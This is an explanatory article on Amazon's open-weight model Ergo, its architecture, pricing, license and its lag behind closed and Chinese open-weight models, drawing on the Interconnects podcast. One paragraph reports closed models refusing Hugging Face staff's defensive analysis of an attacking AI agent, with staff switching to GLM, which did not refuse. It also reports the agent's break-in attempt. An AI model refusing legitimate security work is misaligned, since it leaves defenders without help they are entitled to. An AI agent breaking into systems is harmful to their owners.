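# Amazon's Ergo and the gap between American and Chinese open-weight models

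## Open-weight models, and where America and China stood before Ergo

An open-weight model is an AI language model whose weights anyone can download and use to run it. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. As a rule of thumb, a model with more of them can handle more complex reasoning (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT are closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service. Since early 2025, most of the strongest open-weight models have come from China. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released its own, Ergo. A day later Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, opened *Podcast #21* (2026) by asking co-host Florian Brand whether American open models were back.

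Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard on 22 October, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that outsiders can replicate the work or change it fundamentally. People often apply the term too broadly, to all open-weight models. The research institute Ai2 releases the data and code for its OLMo models, while Alibaba and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek release the weights of their models, including Alibaba's Qwen, without the full data and code. NVIDIA publishes much of the data behind its Nemotron models but withholds the rest. Every release also carries a license, and some licenses impose conditions that open-source software licenses would not.

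### What a company gets with the weights

In its announcement of Ergo, Amazon (2026) reports that customers want open weights so that they can control how they use a model, including by running it on their own hardware or customizing it with their own data. Amazon has a model to promote, but these advantages are real enough. For example, a hospital or bank that runs a downloaded model can keep its records in its own building, whereas a firm that uses a closed model sends every prompt and attached document to somebody else's servers.

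Companies usually customize a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. The owner of a closed model decides how much fine-tuning to allow, if any, while a company that has a model's weights can do as much as its license and its engineers permit. In *Open models recap*, a podcast from late July 2026, Lambert said that companies had mostly fine-tuned Qwen models and the GLM models of the Chinese company Zhipu. Lambert also expected that Kimi K3, then the newest large Chinese model, could very likely match the best closed models in many narrow fields after fine-tuning, though only a few partners had its weights at the time.

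Open-weight models also make customers less dependent on a single supplier. The owner of a closed model can raise its price, retire it or refuse a request, whereas many companies can host an open-weight model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical paper on Zhipu's model of that name, lists in its acknowledgements 21 companies that offered to run the model for customers, including Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, as Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were out, other firms could run the model for customers Moonshot could not serve.

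Brand gave a starker example in the July podcast. Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their models, had found an AI agent trying to break into its systems. Its staff tried to analyze the attack with GPT and Claude, but both models' safeguards blocked the work. They then used GLM, a less capable model that did not refuse.

Even when an open-weight model is free to download, running it costs money. Brand estimated that just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of NVIDIA's B300 chips, which are among the most expensive on the market. Many companies will therefore rent an open-weight model from a host. Their data then leaves their own systems, but they can still choose where it goes and switch hosts later.

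### Experts, tokens and post-training

Kimi K3 is so large because of a design called mixture of experts. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. In the simplest design, the model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into separate blocks, called "experts", and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), so about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters (a little under 4%) are active at once.

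The computing work per token depends mainly on the active parameters, while the memory a server needs depends on the total. A model with few active parameters but a large total can therefore be fairly cheap to run for a cloud company with thousands of customers, yet need far more memory than an office with one good machine has.

Size is also a weaker guide to quality than it once was, because so much now depends on post-training, which is all the training that follows a model's initial long pass over an enormous body of text. Brand describes an early stage in which the model learns a style of response by imitating example answers, and a later one, reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. The strong capabilities come from the later stage, which also takes most of the spending. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training &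 open models*, writes that post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress at the frontier in just 18 months.

Two Chinese releases of 2026 fit that description well. Zhipu produced GLM-5.3 from the base model of GLM-5.2 by post-training alone, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *智谱发布GLM-5.3模型 拥有更强编程能力* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training. The first upgrade took about two months and the second about three, so any ranking of these models soon goes out of date.

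Most of that extra training goes into agentic tasks, jobs in which the model works through many steps by itself. *Vibe Medicine* (2026), a paper on AI in biomedical research, describes a loop in which the model breaks the job down, decides what to do next, calls outside tools, inspects the results and changes its strategy if necessary. In one of Moonshot's internal tests, K3.1 Pro had to get a simulated human body to walk. It built the simulator on top of an existing anatomical model, ran experiments, diagnosed what had gone wrong and adjusted the controller, over 167 rounds of work and 420 reviews. The figure collapsed within seconds at first, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. Moonshot chose this example as a showpiece, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles everyday work, but it illustrates the kind of job makers now have in mind when they call a model "agentic".

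### From Llama to Kimi

Meta led the field at first. It released LLaMA in February 2023, Llama 2 that July, and Llama 3 and 3.1 in April and July of 2024. Lambert's Harvard lecture includes a timeline of the key open-weight models. Through July 2024, it has four entries from Meta, two from the French company Mistral and only one from China, DeepSeek V2. Only one of the next eleven entries, which run from December 2024 to August 2026, is American. Lambert chose the entries and has campaigned for more American investment in open models, but the shift is so large that only a very different selection would remove it.

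DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 was a reasoning model, which wrote out its working at length before it answered. Other Chinese companies followed within months. Alibaba released its Qwen3 family in April 2025, and MiniMax released M1 in June. In July, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, released GLM-4.5.

The only American entry is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 while keeping its GPT models closed. A year later, Lambert and Brand still wanted a successor. When they tried to recall what else American companies had released in 2025, they named Google's Gemma 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron and, as an afterthought, Meta's Llama 4.

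Zhipu released GLM-5 in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June. GLM-5.2 seems to have changed some people's habits. Lambert kept meeting people in San Francisco who used it for part of their real programming work, and Brand used it for clean-up and other routine jobs, largely because it was fast and good enough.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. The Next Web's *Moonshot unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open AI model* put it at 2.8 trillion parameters, while Fortune put DeepSeek's V4 at 1.6 trillion. The same day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) referred in passing to open-weight models as a category led by Chinese companies. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) describes the update as focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. Moonshot announced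 K3.1 Pro on 23 October.

These dates need care because a model's weights are no longer necessarily available at launch. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, eleven days after announcing the model, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Zhipu promised to release GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch. Moonshot set a deadline of 4 November for K3.1 Pro's weights, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release on the 5th.

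In Lambert's *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), a podcast of 25 October, Brand said that makers increasingly keep exclusive access to their models for a few weeks before releasing the weights. Until then the model is effectively closed, so estimates of how far one country trails the other can shift by a couple of weeks depending on whether they use the launch date or the date the weights were released. The delay does have some benefit. A year earlier, makers released the weights without waiting, and for a while hardly anyone could run them because the software for serving models did not yet support the new design. By autumn 2026 that support usually arrived on the first day.

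### The American field in the autumn of 2026

At the end of July, Lambert sorted the makers of the largest open-weight models into tiers. Lambert placed Moonshot and Zhipu at the frontier, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen as close competitors. No American company was in either tier. Small models suit narrow jobs and cheap hardware, and Lambert thought Google's Gemma was matching Qwen in adoption among them, though researchers still built most of their experiments around Qwen.

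More American companies were also joining in than the year before. Arcee and Poolside, both small developers, had been releasing models through 2026, and four larger efforts made up the field that Ergo would enter:

- **Beam** came from Reflection AI on 5 October; in July Lambert had still been teasing the startup for a model that was perpetually "coming soon".
- **Muse Spark Open** is the open-weight member of Muse, the family with which Meta followed Llama, and Lambert was already discussing its license in the October lecture.
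- **Nemotron 3 Ultra**, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has 550 billion parameters in total, and Amazon, which offers it to cloud customers, presents it as a model for agents that run for a long time without supervision.
- **Inkling 2 Small** came on 5 November from Thinking Machines, a startup that also sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker and whose first model, the trillion-parameter Inkling, had struck Lambert as decent without being a leader.

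Lambert judged Inkling 2 Small the best of these, which made it the top American open-weight model on 30 November 2026. Lambert placed it at about the level of GLM-5.3, which Zhipu had announced in August. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranked above both. Despite its strong test results, when Lambert asked users for their impressions in October, some thought it was fine and others were disappointed. Lambert wondered whether Moonshot had slightly overdone the reinforcement learning. Even so, no American company had an open-weight model that matched it.

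In July, Lambert had guessed that one American company would join the leading Chinese group by late November. The likeliest candidates on Lambert's list, which did not include Amazon, were NVIDIA, Thinking Machines and Reflection. None of the three had joined the group by then, though Thinking Machines had come closest.

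## What Amazon released

Amazon was understandably absent from Lambert's list. Its own language models, the Nova family, were closed, and the company abandoned most of them during 2026.

### From Nova to Ergo

*The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a technical report dated March 2025, describes the first Nova models. That December, Amazon (2025) announced four more, called Nova 2, at re:Invent, the yearly conference of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It also announced Nova Act, a service for building agents that operate a web browser, and Nova Forge, which lets companies mix their own data into Nova's training. According to Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025), Amazon was trying to show that it was more than a cheap place to run other companies' models.

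Nova never became a household name, and its models cost a lot to run for what they delivered, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models*. Amazon stopped developing its high-end models, Premier and Omni, along with the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas, though existing customers could keep using them. Some employees called this "KTLO" mode, for "keep the lights on". Amazon kept Nova 2 Lite, the speech model Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act.

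Amazon's AI leadership also changed. Rohit Prasad, who had spread the company's effort across text, image and video models, left at the end of 2025. Peter DeSantis took over a merged group that December and concentrated its staff and computing power on fewer projects. David Luan, who had founded Amazon's AGI Lab (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), left in February 2026, and Amazon shut the lab. Accounts differ on when it closed. The Next Web wrote that it had covered the closure months before the cuts to Nova, while *OpenAI has ChatGPT, Anthropic has Claude, Google has Gemini*, another article on the cuts, reported that an 80-person AGI research office in San Francisco closed one week before them.

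What remained went to a new team, Frontier Model Research, led by Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley robotics researcher who came to Amazon in 2024 when it acquired the startup Covariant. Faisal (2026) reported in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* that Amazon had assembled the team eleven months before launching Ergo, the team's first model. That is quick for a model of this size, although the team presumably inherited a good deal from Nova.

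Reuters had reported that a new Amazon flagship model would probably appear at re:Invent, and The Next Web thought it might keep the Nova name. But observers had little reason to expect a strong model from a company that, according to The Next Web, had just quit a race it never led. They had even less reason to expect downloadable weights, which that article did not mention. AWS already offered more than 100 open-weight models through Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, but Gillin (2026) noted in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Ergo was the first it had built from scratch.

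Amazon had earlier argued against open weights, at least for customers who wanted to add their own expertise to a model. Its pitch for Nova Forge listed further training of an open-weight model as one of three unsatisfactory compromises. Amazon warned that without the original training data, the model could get worse at basic skills such as following instructions. By December 2026 the pitch had changed, and Amazon was offering an open-weight model of its own. Customers had been asking for one from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

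### How the model is built

Amazon designed Ergo for software engineering and other agentic tasks. An engineer can give it a design document and get back a working feature, and a legal team can have it check contracts against company policy. In one demonstration, Amazon gave it a 31-word request for a web page for playing chess, and Ergo wrote the rules, the board and a computer opponent without further help. Chess programmers test such code by counting all legal move sequences of a given length and comparing the totals with known values. Ergo's totals matched exactly. However, Amazon chose the demonstration, and chess programs are among the best-documented kinds of software.

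Ergo is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion, or 5%, for each token. It therefore does about half as much computing per token as Kimi K3 and, at the same numerical precision, needs about 40% as much memory.

Ergo has 256 routed experts and one shared expert, according to TrustList's *Ergo*, a software directory entry that draws on Amazon's announcement and the model card (the technical description that accompanies the download). A routing component picks 8 of the routed experts for each token, and every token also passes through the shared expert. Designers usually add a shared expert to hold knowledge that is useful for almost any token, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it.

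Eight out of 256 is one in 32, or about 3%, which seems at odds with an active share of 5%. The difference comes from the parts that work on every token, including the shared expert and the attention layers, which relate each token to those before it. If the routed experts are all the same size, two equations are enough to estimate how large these parts are. Call the routed experts' parameters R and everything else S, both in billions:

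R + S = 1,100

R/32 + S = 55

Solving for R and S gives about 1,079 billion and 21 billion. Each token therefore uses about 34 billion parameters from its eight chosen experts, plus the 21 billion that every token uses. Amazon's total and active parameter counts are at least consistent with TrustList's expert numbers.

The context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, is 1,048,576 tokens, which makers round to "a million". That is enough for several long novels or a fairly large code base. A single response can run to 128,000 tokens. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, gives the same limits and parameter counts.

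Ergo reads and writes only text. This matters little for an agent that works through code files and typed commands, but a developer cannot give it a screenshot of a broken web page, and a legal team would have to convert scanned contracts to text with other software first. The Hugging Face listing gives English as the model's only language, though the tag may just be incomplete.

### Price and speed

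On Bedrock, Ergo costs $1 per million tokens the model reads (input) and $3 per million tokens it writes (output). Cached input, which is text the server processed in an earlier request and kept for reuse, costs $0.03 per million tokens.

The cached price matters a lot for agents, because an agent normally sends its whole history back to the model at every step. A job of 100 steps with an average history of 50,000 tokens uses 5 million input tokens, which cost $5 at the full price, or about $0.39 if 95% of them are cached. If the model writes 1,000 tokens per step, the output adds $0.30 in either case.

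DeSantis called these prices "a fraction of the cost of models of similar capabilities" and told the conference they were not a promotion. Amazon's own figures suggest a smaller advantage over the closest open-weight rival, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. On an internal set of software tasks, Ergo averaged $1.41 per task, about 11% less than K3.1 Pro's $1.58. DeSantis may have had closed models in mind. The difference in time was larger, with Ergo taking 14.3 minutes per task and K3.1 Pro taking 21.7. Amazon describes this as 50% faster, which is correct for tasks completed per hour, but each task takes about a third less time.

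Much of that speed comes from hardware. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3, a chip Amazon designed. A second mode, Turbo, reaches 2,200. A response of the maximum length takes a little over five minutes at the ordinary speed and just under one in Turbo. AWS told customers that Turbo doesn't change the model or its results.

Turbo runs on a system called Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip built around SRAM, a very fast memory that sits on the processor. This helps because a model's writing speed often depends less on arithmetic than on how quickly the processor can fetch parameters from memory. Even at half a byte each, 55 billion active parameters take up 27.5 gigabytes, and on the simplest accounting the system has to fetch them again for every token. Writing 400 tokens a second then means moving 11 terabytes a second, and writing 2,200 means moving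 about 60. Servers can reduce this, for example by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, but ordinary memory would still have trouble supplying data that fast. SRAM is fast enough, but it holds far less data per chip.

Few customers can use Turbo yet. Amazon opened it as a limited preview without announcing a price, and DeSantis promised more capacity in the new year. Both speeds are Amazon's own figures, and ModelIndex.ai's price tracker, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), had no measured speed for Bedrock on 3 December.

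DeSantis runs both chip design and AI models at Amazon, and the company says it designed Ergo and Trainium3SR together. This raised a question about running Ergo on other hardware. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that found it a little unclear how easily companies could run the model themselves at first, even though it works with vLLM and SGLang, the most popular programs for serving open-weight models. Other companies seem to have managed to host it, since ModelIndex.ai listed nine providers, including Amazon, two days after the release. The cheapest charged $0.90 for input and $2.70 for output. Featherless, which matched Amazon's price, did not offer the full model, limiting the context to about 262,000 tokens.

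### Why Hugging Face lists 598 billion parameters

Amazon's Hugging Face page for Ergo lists "598B parameters", just over half of the model's 1.1 trillion. This is probably because the site counts stored numbers, and most of the numbers in the version it counted hold two parameters each.

TrustList lists three versions of the download, which use different amounts of space per parameter. The largest is 2.22 terabytes and uses the BF16 format, which takes two bytes per parameter. That works out to 1.11 trillion parameters, in line with Amazon's figure. A model with 598 billion parameters would take up only about 1.2 terabytes in that format.

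The smallest version, at 626 gigabytes, uses MXFP4, which takes four bits per parameter, so the file packs two parameters into each byte. A counter that does not unpack them will count each pair as one 8-bit number. This would also explain why the page has the tag "8-bit precision" next to "mxfp4".

The arithmetic comes out close to the label:

- **Packed parameters:** half of 1.11 trillion is 555 billion stored bytes.
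- **Scales:** four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so MXFP4 adds one 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 parameters, and 1.11 trillion divided by 32 is about 35 billion.
- **Unpacked layers:** these two add up to 590 billion, and the last 8 billion can come from layers that Amazon left at higher precision, where each parameter counts as one instead of roughly half.

The size of the smallest file provides a separate check on the total parameter count. If each of the 598 billion stored numbers took one byte, the file would be 598 gigabytes. It is 28 gigabytes larger, which suggests that about 28 billion of the numbers are unpacked two-byte parameters. The other 570 billion bytes are packed parameters and scales. Every 17 of these bytes contain 32 parameters, packed into 16 bytes, and a one-byte scale, so there are about 1.07 trillion packed parameters. Adding the 28 billion unpacked ones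 gives a total of about 1.10 trillion.

The 28 billion is also fairly close to the 21 billion parameters that, by the earlier estimate, are used for every token. Those are the parameters developers most often leave uncompressed, because errors in them affect everything the model writes. All of this is inferred from rounded file sizes, but the two totals agree to within 1%, and a model half the size would probably not produce the same numbers.

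File sizes matter more than the label to a company that wants to run Ergo itself. An NVIDIA B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the MXFP4 version needs at least three chips, which leaves some memory for the text the model is processing. The BF16 version nearly fills the memory of an eight-chip server.

### Training data, computing power and safety tests

Amazon calls Ergo "fully open-weights", but it is not open source in Lambert's sense. Amazon's earlier warning about Nova Forge's competitors therefore applies to Ergo too. A customer who trains Ergo further without the original data risks damaging its basic skills.

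The only information about the training data in the announcement is that Amazon excluded the tasks used in its internal tests. That helps in judging the scores, but it doesn't show where the data came from. Neither TrustList's summary of the announcement and model card nor Millward's detailed report on the launch gives the sources of the data, the amount of computing power used in training, or any results from safety tests. Amazon may still have published these details, since a model card can contain information that summaries leave out, but if so, it did not emphasize them.

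The missing computing figure is hard to estimate from outside Amazon. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For Ergo that is about 3.3 × 10²³ operations per trillion tokens, but the total can't be calculated without knowing the number of tokens. The rule is also little help in estimating the computation used for reinforcement learning, on which Amazon probably relied heavily. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Amazon reached this level with little computation or with more than its rivals used.

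Developers often train a new model partly on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. Information about the training data would also help show whether Ergo was trained on outputs from Claude, GPT or a Chinese model, which buyers cannot tell from its size or price.

AWS leaves much of the safety work to customers. Millward reported that anyone who downloads, fine-tunes or hosts Ergo is responsible for evaluating and safeguarding that deployment, including protecting the data that passes through it. Some of this is unavoidable, because Amazon can't monitor and block misuse of a copy on somebody else's server as the owner of a closed model can, and further training can weaken the model's learned refusals. Amazon's license requires users to follow an acceptable-use policy, but a hospital or bank that has to evaluate Ergo for itself would benefit from seeing what Amazon tested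 before the release, such as how readily the model helps with a cyberattack or how often it takes actions that nobody asked for.

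## Lambert and Brand: an American model within the Chinese range

Lambert and Brand discussed Ergo the day after Amazon released it, on their monthly podcast of quick reactions to AI news, published in Lambert's *Interconnects* (2026). They set aside about ten minutes for Ergo and the licenses that companies attach to such models. Lambert argued that Ergo trails the best closed models by about as much as Chinese open-weight models usually have, whereas earlier American open-weight models were months further behind. Brand found the model interesting but disliked its license.

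### What the speakers have at stake

Both speakers work in the field they were assessing. Lambert helped build Ai2's OLMo models and in August 2025 started the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models. In the October lecture, Lambert gave several reasons for this work. One was that the United States is losing its hold on AI science because its companies keep their models closed. Another, more personal reason was that open models offered a distinctive career to someone who had not started out as an AI insider.

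Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a new nonprofit that works on post-training. Researchers in that field usually start from a model someone else has trained and released, so they depend on a steady supply of good models as well as on funding. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a talk at Cornell on 20 November, Lambert warned that the full post-training of a frontier model was quickly moving out of most researchers' reach, much as the first stage of training had by early 2023. Lambert has also said it isn't clear how the field will pay for its next generations of open models.

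Brand specializes in evaluating models, writes for Interconnects and appears on its podcast. Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026) reviewed a month of releases, including DeepSeek V4 and Gemma 4. Brand works for Prime Intellect, a startup that has raised more than $150 million and helps companies train models on their own products. Its sales pitch is that reinforcement learning has made this worthwhile for ordinary companies, which no longer have to leave model development to a handful of laboratories. Companies are already post-training open models this way, according to the investment firm Intel Capital's page on the startup. Prime Intellect's individual investors include John Schulman of Thinking Machines, which makes Inkling 2 Small.

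Lambert and Brand would therefore both benefit from more good open-weight models, especially ones that American companies feel safe building on. This gives them a reason to see any strong American release as a turning point. But their work also puts them in contact with the people who use these models, and their interests don't always make them optimistic. Lambert was pessimistic about American open models as recently as mid-November, although a pessimistic essay can also help a campaign for funding.

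### How Lambert reached the conclusion

Lambert first ranked the models by their scores on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of tests that the company Artificial Analysis runs independently of the models' makers. Lambert put Ergo at about 38 as of 2 December. Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3.1 Pro was in the low 40s, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was perhaps in the low 30s, with Inkling 2 Small roughly level with GLM-5.3. Ergo was therefore the best American open-weight model but not the best overall.

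These were rough figures, quoted in conversation, but other results support the order. Amazon puts Ergo between K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 on the three public tests it features most prominently in its announcement. In an essay of 28 October on the new version of the index, Lambert called indices of this kind "incredibly useful" and "massively flawed". Lambert thought the previous version had scored open-weight models too generously, but Ergo's 38 comes from the new, stricter version.

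A ranking doesn't show how much time separates two models, so Lambert asked Brand to guess how many months Ergo was behind the closed frontier, meaning the best score any publicly available closed model had reached by a given date. Brand guessed four to five. Lambert had looked up the answer before the recording, and it was six.

This figure is the time since a closed model first reached Ergo's score. The Intelligence Index is poorly suited to measuring this lag because its component tests change between versions. Lambert instead uses scales designed to compare models released at different times, such as Artificial Analysis's Progress Index or the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI.

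Interconnects plots the best closed, American open-weight and Chinese open-weight models over time. Lambert said that the Chinese models had been four to six months behind the closed ones, depending on the measure, and the American open-weight models eight to nine. As far as he could remember, Inkling 2 Small was still closer to the old American range. Ergo's six-month lag was two or three months shorter than that of its American predecessors, making it the first American open-weight model within the Chinese range.

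### How well the figures hold up

Lambert's estimate of six months looks right. A day later, Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and a newsletter about language models, did a similar calculation with the Progress Index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he found that Ergo was 175 days behind on the day of its release. Lambert may have used the same index, in which case the agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the accuracy of the index.

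Lambert matched Ergo to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Raschka matched it to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June. They may have chosen differently because Lambert was looking for the last closed model that Ergo had overtaken, and Raschka for the first closed model to score at least as high as Ergo.

Six months is also the far end of Lambert's range for Chinese models. The six months before 1 December total 183 days, so on Raschka's figures Ergo is inside the range by about a week. An error of a few weeks in either number would be enough to put it outside.

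A bigger problem is that the best Chinese models may have moved ahead of the range. Raschka found that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in July, and that K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Lambert's range may partly reflect the months between releases, since a model's lag grows daily until a better one replaces it. But Ergo's lag of 175 days was also measured at release, and it is nearly three times K3.1 Pro's. Ergo has matched the lag that has been typical of Chinese open-weight models, but Moonshot's newest model has a much shorter one.

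The comparison could also change soon. In the October essay, Lambert expected the leading open-weight developers to make substantial progress on the index within two or three months, around the turn of the year, with their next major models, perhaps GLM 6 or Kimi 3.5.

Lambert's claim that this was the first time also needs qualifying. According to Raschka, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was just 71 days behind the closed frontier when it came out in July 2024, much closer than Ergo is. Ergo was the first American open-weight model to come near the Chinese models after they had taken the lead. Lambert's opening question, whether American open models were "back", fits the record better.

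### Why six months behind could be close enough

Lambert was "cautiously very optimistic" and could imagine looking back on Ergo as the start of a very big change that nobody had seen coming. Part of the reason was that Lambert saw Ergo as a fairly standard design from a cloud company that was finally doing something reasonable.

It is reasonable because of what else Amazon sells. Amazon rents out computing power and designs its own chips to supply it. When good models are cheap and plentiful, customers have more reason to rent computers to run them. Economists call products that people use together complements, and a seller of one usually wants the other to be cheap. NVIDIA has a similar motive for giving away Nemotron. If Lambert is right about these motives, Ergo is less likely to be a one-off than a model released mainly for prestige.

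Lambert's other reason was mainly about who made the model. Lambert said companies building on open-weight models, which have mostly been Chinese, needed stable and trusted American suppliers, because a single cyberattack using a Chinese model could lead the government to cut off access to all Chinese models. Lambert thinks that would be bad policy but considers it a real possibility. Amazon's customers seem to share some of this concern. According to Lambert's summary of an Amazon earnings call, the company's chief executive said customers wanted a good open model and worried about depending on China in the long run.

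Losing access would be expensive for a company that had already customized a Chinese model. Post-training adjusts the parameters of one model, and a company cannot simply transfer those adjustments to another. It could reuse its training examples and tests, but it would have to pay for the training again and check whether the new model performed as well in its product.

Such a company can choose Ergo even if it doesn't beat K3.1 Pro, as long as building on an American model no longer means giving up much quality. That loss in quality was fairly obvious when American models were eight or nine months behind the closed frontier. At six months it is smaller, and for a narrow job it may disappear once the company has trained the model on its own data. Nobody could have shown this for Ergo by 2 December, since customers had only had the weights for a day.

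In his February 2026 essay *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert observed that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off excited discussion about how close open models have come to the closed frontier. GLM-5 had prompted the discussion at that time. Ergo's case is different because it is American, but a single release can't establish a trend.

### Brand's objection to the license

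Brand was at least as positive as Lambert about Ergo's abilities. A guess of four to five months was, if anything, too generous, and Brand said the model looked "pretty interesting". Brand also saw Ergo as part of a wider movement in which everyone in the United States suddenly seemed to be releasing open models and putting pressure on China.

Brand objected to Amazon releasing Ergo under a revenue-gated license, which makes the model free until a user's revenue passes a set amount, after which further terms apply. Before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Brand had spent a lot of time reading licenses. After R1, developers switched to permissive licenses, which let anyone use, change and sell a model with almost no conditions. Brand complained that everyone was now switching to revenue gates, which felt like "two steps backwards" after the whole field had seen the benefits of permissive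 terms.

Brand also doubted that the license made business sense for Amazon. The company and its cloud division already earn so much that Brand couldn't imagine income from Ergo's license making any difference, at least for now, yet Amazon and every potential customer have to do the legal work. Brand asked why Amazon hadn't used Apache, a standard permissive license that most corporate lawyers already know.

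Lambert didn't really defend the license but suggested that Amazon was probably trying to serve customers who already used its services. Lambert also pointed out that companies in both countries were divided, and that NVIDIA and Thinking Machines still used very open licenses, so Brand's "everyone" was an exaggeration. In the October lecture, Lambert noted that Google had moved in the opposite direction, dropping its custom terms for Gemma and releasing Gemma 4 under Apache. The same lecture lists revenue gates in the licenses of two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, so the practice isn't limited to American companies.

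Brand largely assumed that the revenue gate would earn Amazon little and inconvenience customers needlessly. Lambert wanted to ask the companies whether revenue sharing was working for them, and called this a crucial question for whether it would last. If the gates bring in substantial revenue, they could help fund the next generation of models, which Lambert has described in other recent talks as an unsolved funding problem. If they don't, Brand is probably right that the companies would be better off without them.

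Brand's complaint does not change the six-month figure, but it does bear on Lambert's hope for a trusted American supplier. The companies Lambert has in mind want to train a model further, put it into products and sometimes host it for others, so they need to know what they will owe if the business grows. Brand's employer works with such companies, so it is not surprising that Brand noticed the problem first.

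### What changed after 14 November

Lambert had been much less hopeful two and a half weeks earlier. Jensen Huang had just resigned as chief executive of NVIDIA, and in an essay of 14 November Lambert called this a major setback for American open models. Huang had funded them heavily, and Lambert thought that funding would very likely end. He described Inkling 2 Small as the best Western open-weight model in a while, but "far behind" Kimi K3.1 Pro.

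Lambert also endorsed Dylan Patel's explanation of why nobody in America had spent a few billion dollars to build and release a better model than Kimi or DeepSeek. Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, told an interviewer that the country was short of available talent, not money. He said most of the best people work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the rest are spread across a hundred startups. He thought Moonshot's staff were better than those of Thinking Machines and probably as good as those of the top American laboratories, though Moonshot had far less computing power. He therefore expected an American competitor to lose unless it had an advantage in scale.

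Moonshot's K3.1 Pro remained the leading open-weight model between that essay and the podcast. The scoring hadn't changed either, since Artificial Analysis had introduced version 5 of its index in October. The difference was Ergo, which on Lambert's rough figures closed between half and 70% of the gap of about ten points between Inkling 2 Small and K3.1 Pro. Lambert could therefore reasonably call Inkling 2 Small far behind in November and be encouraged by Ergo in December.

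Ergo doesn't refute Patel, however, because Amazon has its own chips and one of the world's largest cloud businesses, the kind of advantage in scale that Patel said an American competitor would need. Lambert had mentioned Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, in the November essay as one of the people most likely to support open models now that Huang was gone. But Lambert was thinking of political support and funding, and said on the podcast that the model itself was a surprise.

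On the day Amazon released Ergo, NVIDIA announced that its next large open model, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027. The company had evidently not abandoned open models along with Huang, although the announcement doesn't show how much it will spend on them in later years. Lambert felt sorry for the researchers, who now had to meet a public deadline.

Lambert forecast in July that an American company would join the leading Chinese group by late November. That forecast also looked better once Ergo arrived, though it came a day late. Whether Ergo counts depends on how strictly the group is defined, since it scores higher than Zhipu's latest model but lower than Moonshot's. In the November essay, Lambert set a higher standard, saying that a lasting solution would require an American developer of open models that was truly at the frontier. Amazon has not yet met that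 standard, because its model is six months behind the best closed ones.

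## Two other readings: America still trails, and control matters more than rank

Some people who commented on Ergo in its first days were less excited than Lambert, pointing out that it ranks below Moonshot's best model and that one good release doesn't make Amazon a leading lab. Amazon and several of its business partners argued that many customers care less about having the top-ranked model than about having an American one that they can run, adapt and afford.

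### Second place

Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester said that Ergo lets Amazon keep competing "but it doesn't leapfrog anyone" (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*). He considered the release typical of Amazon, which often builds its own version of something it already sells for others. AWS also hosts Chinese models, and can now offer Ergo as a non-Chinese alternative.

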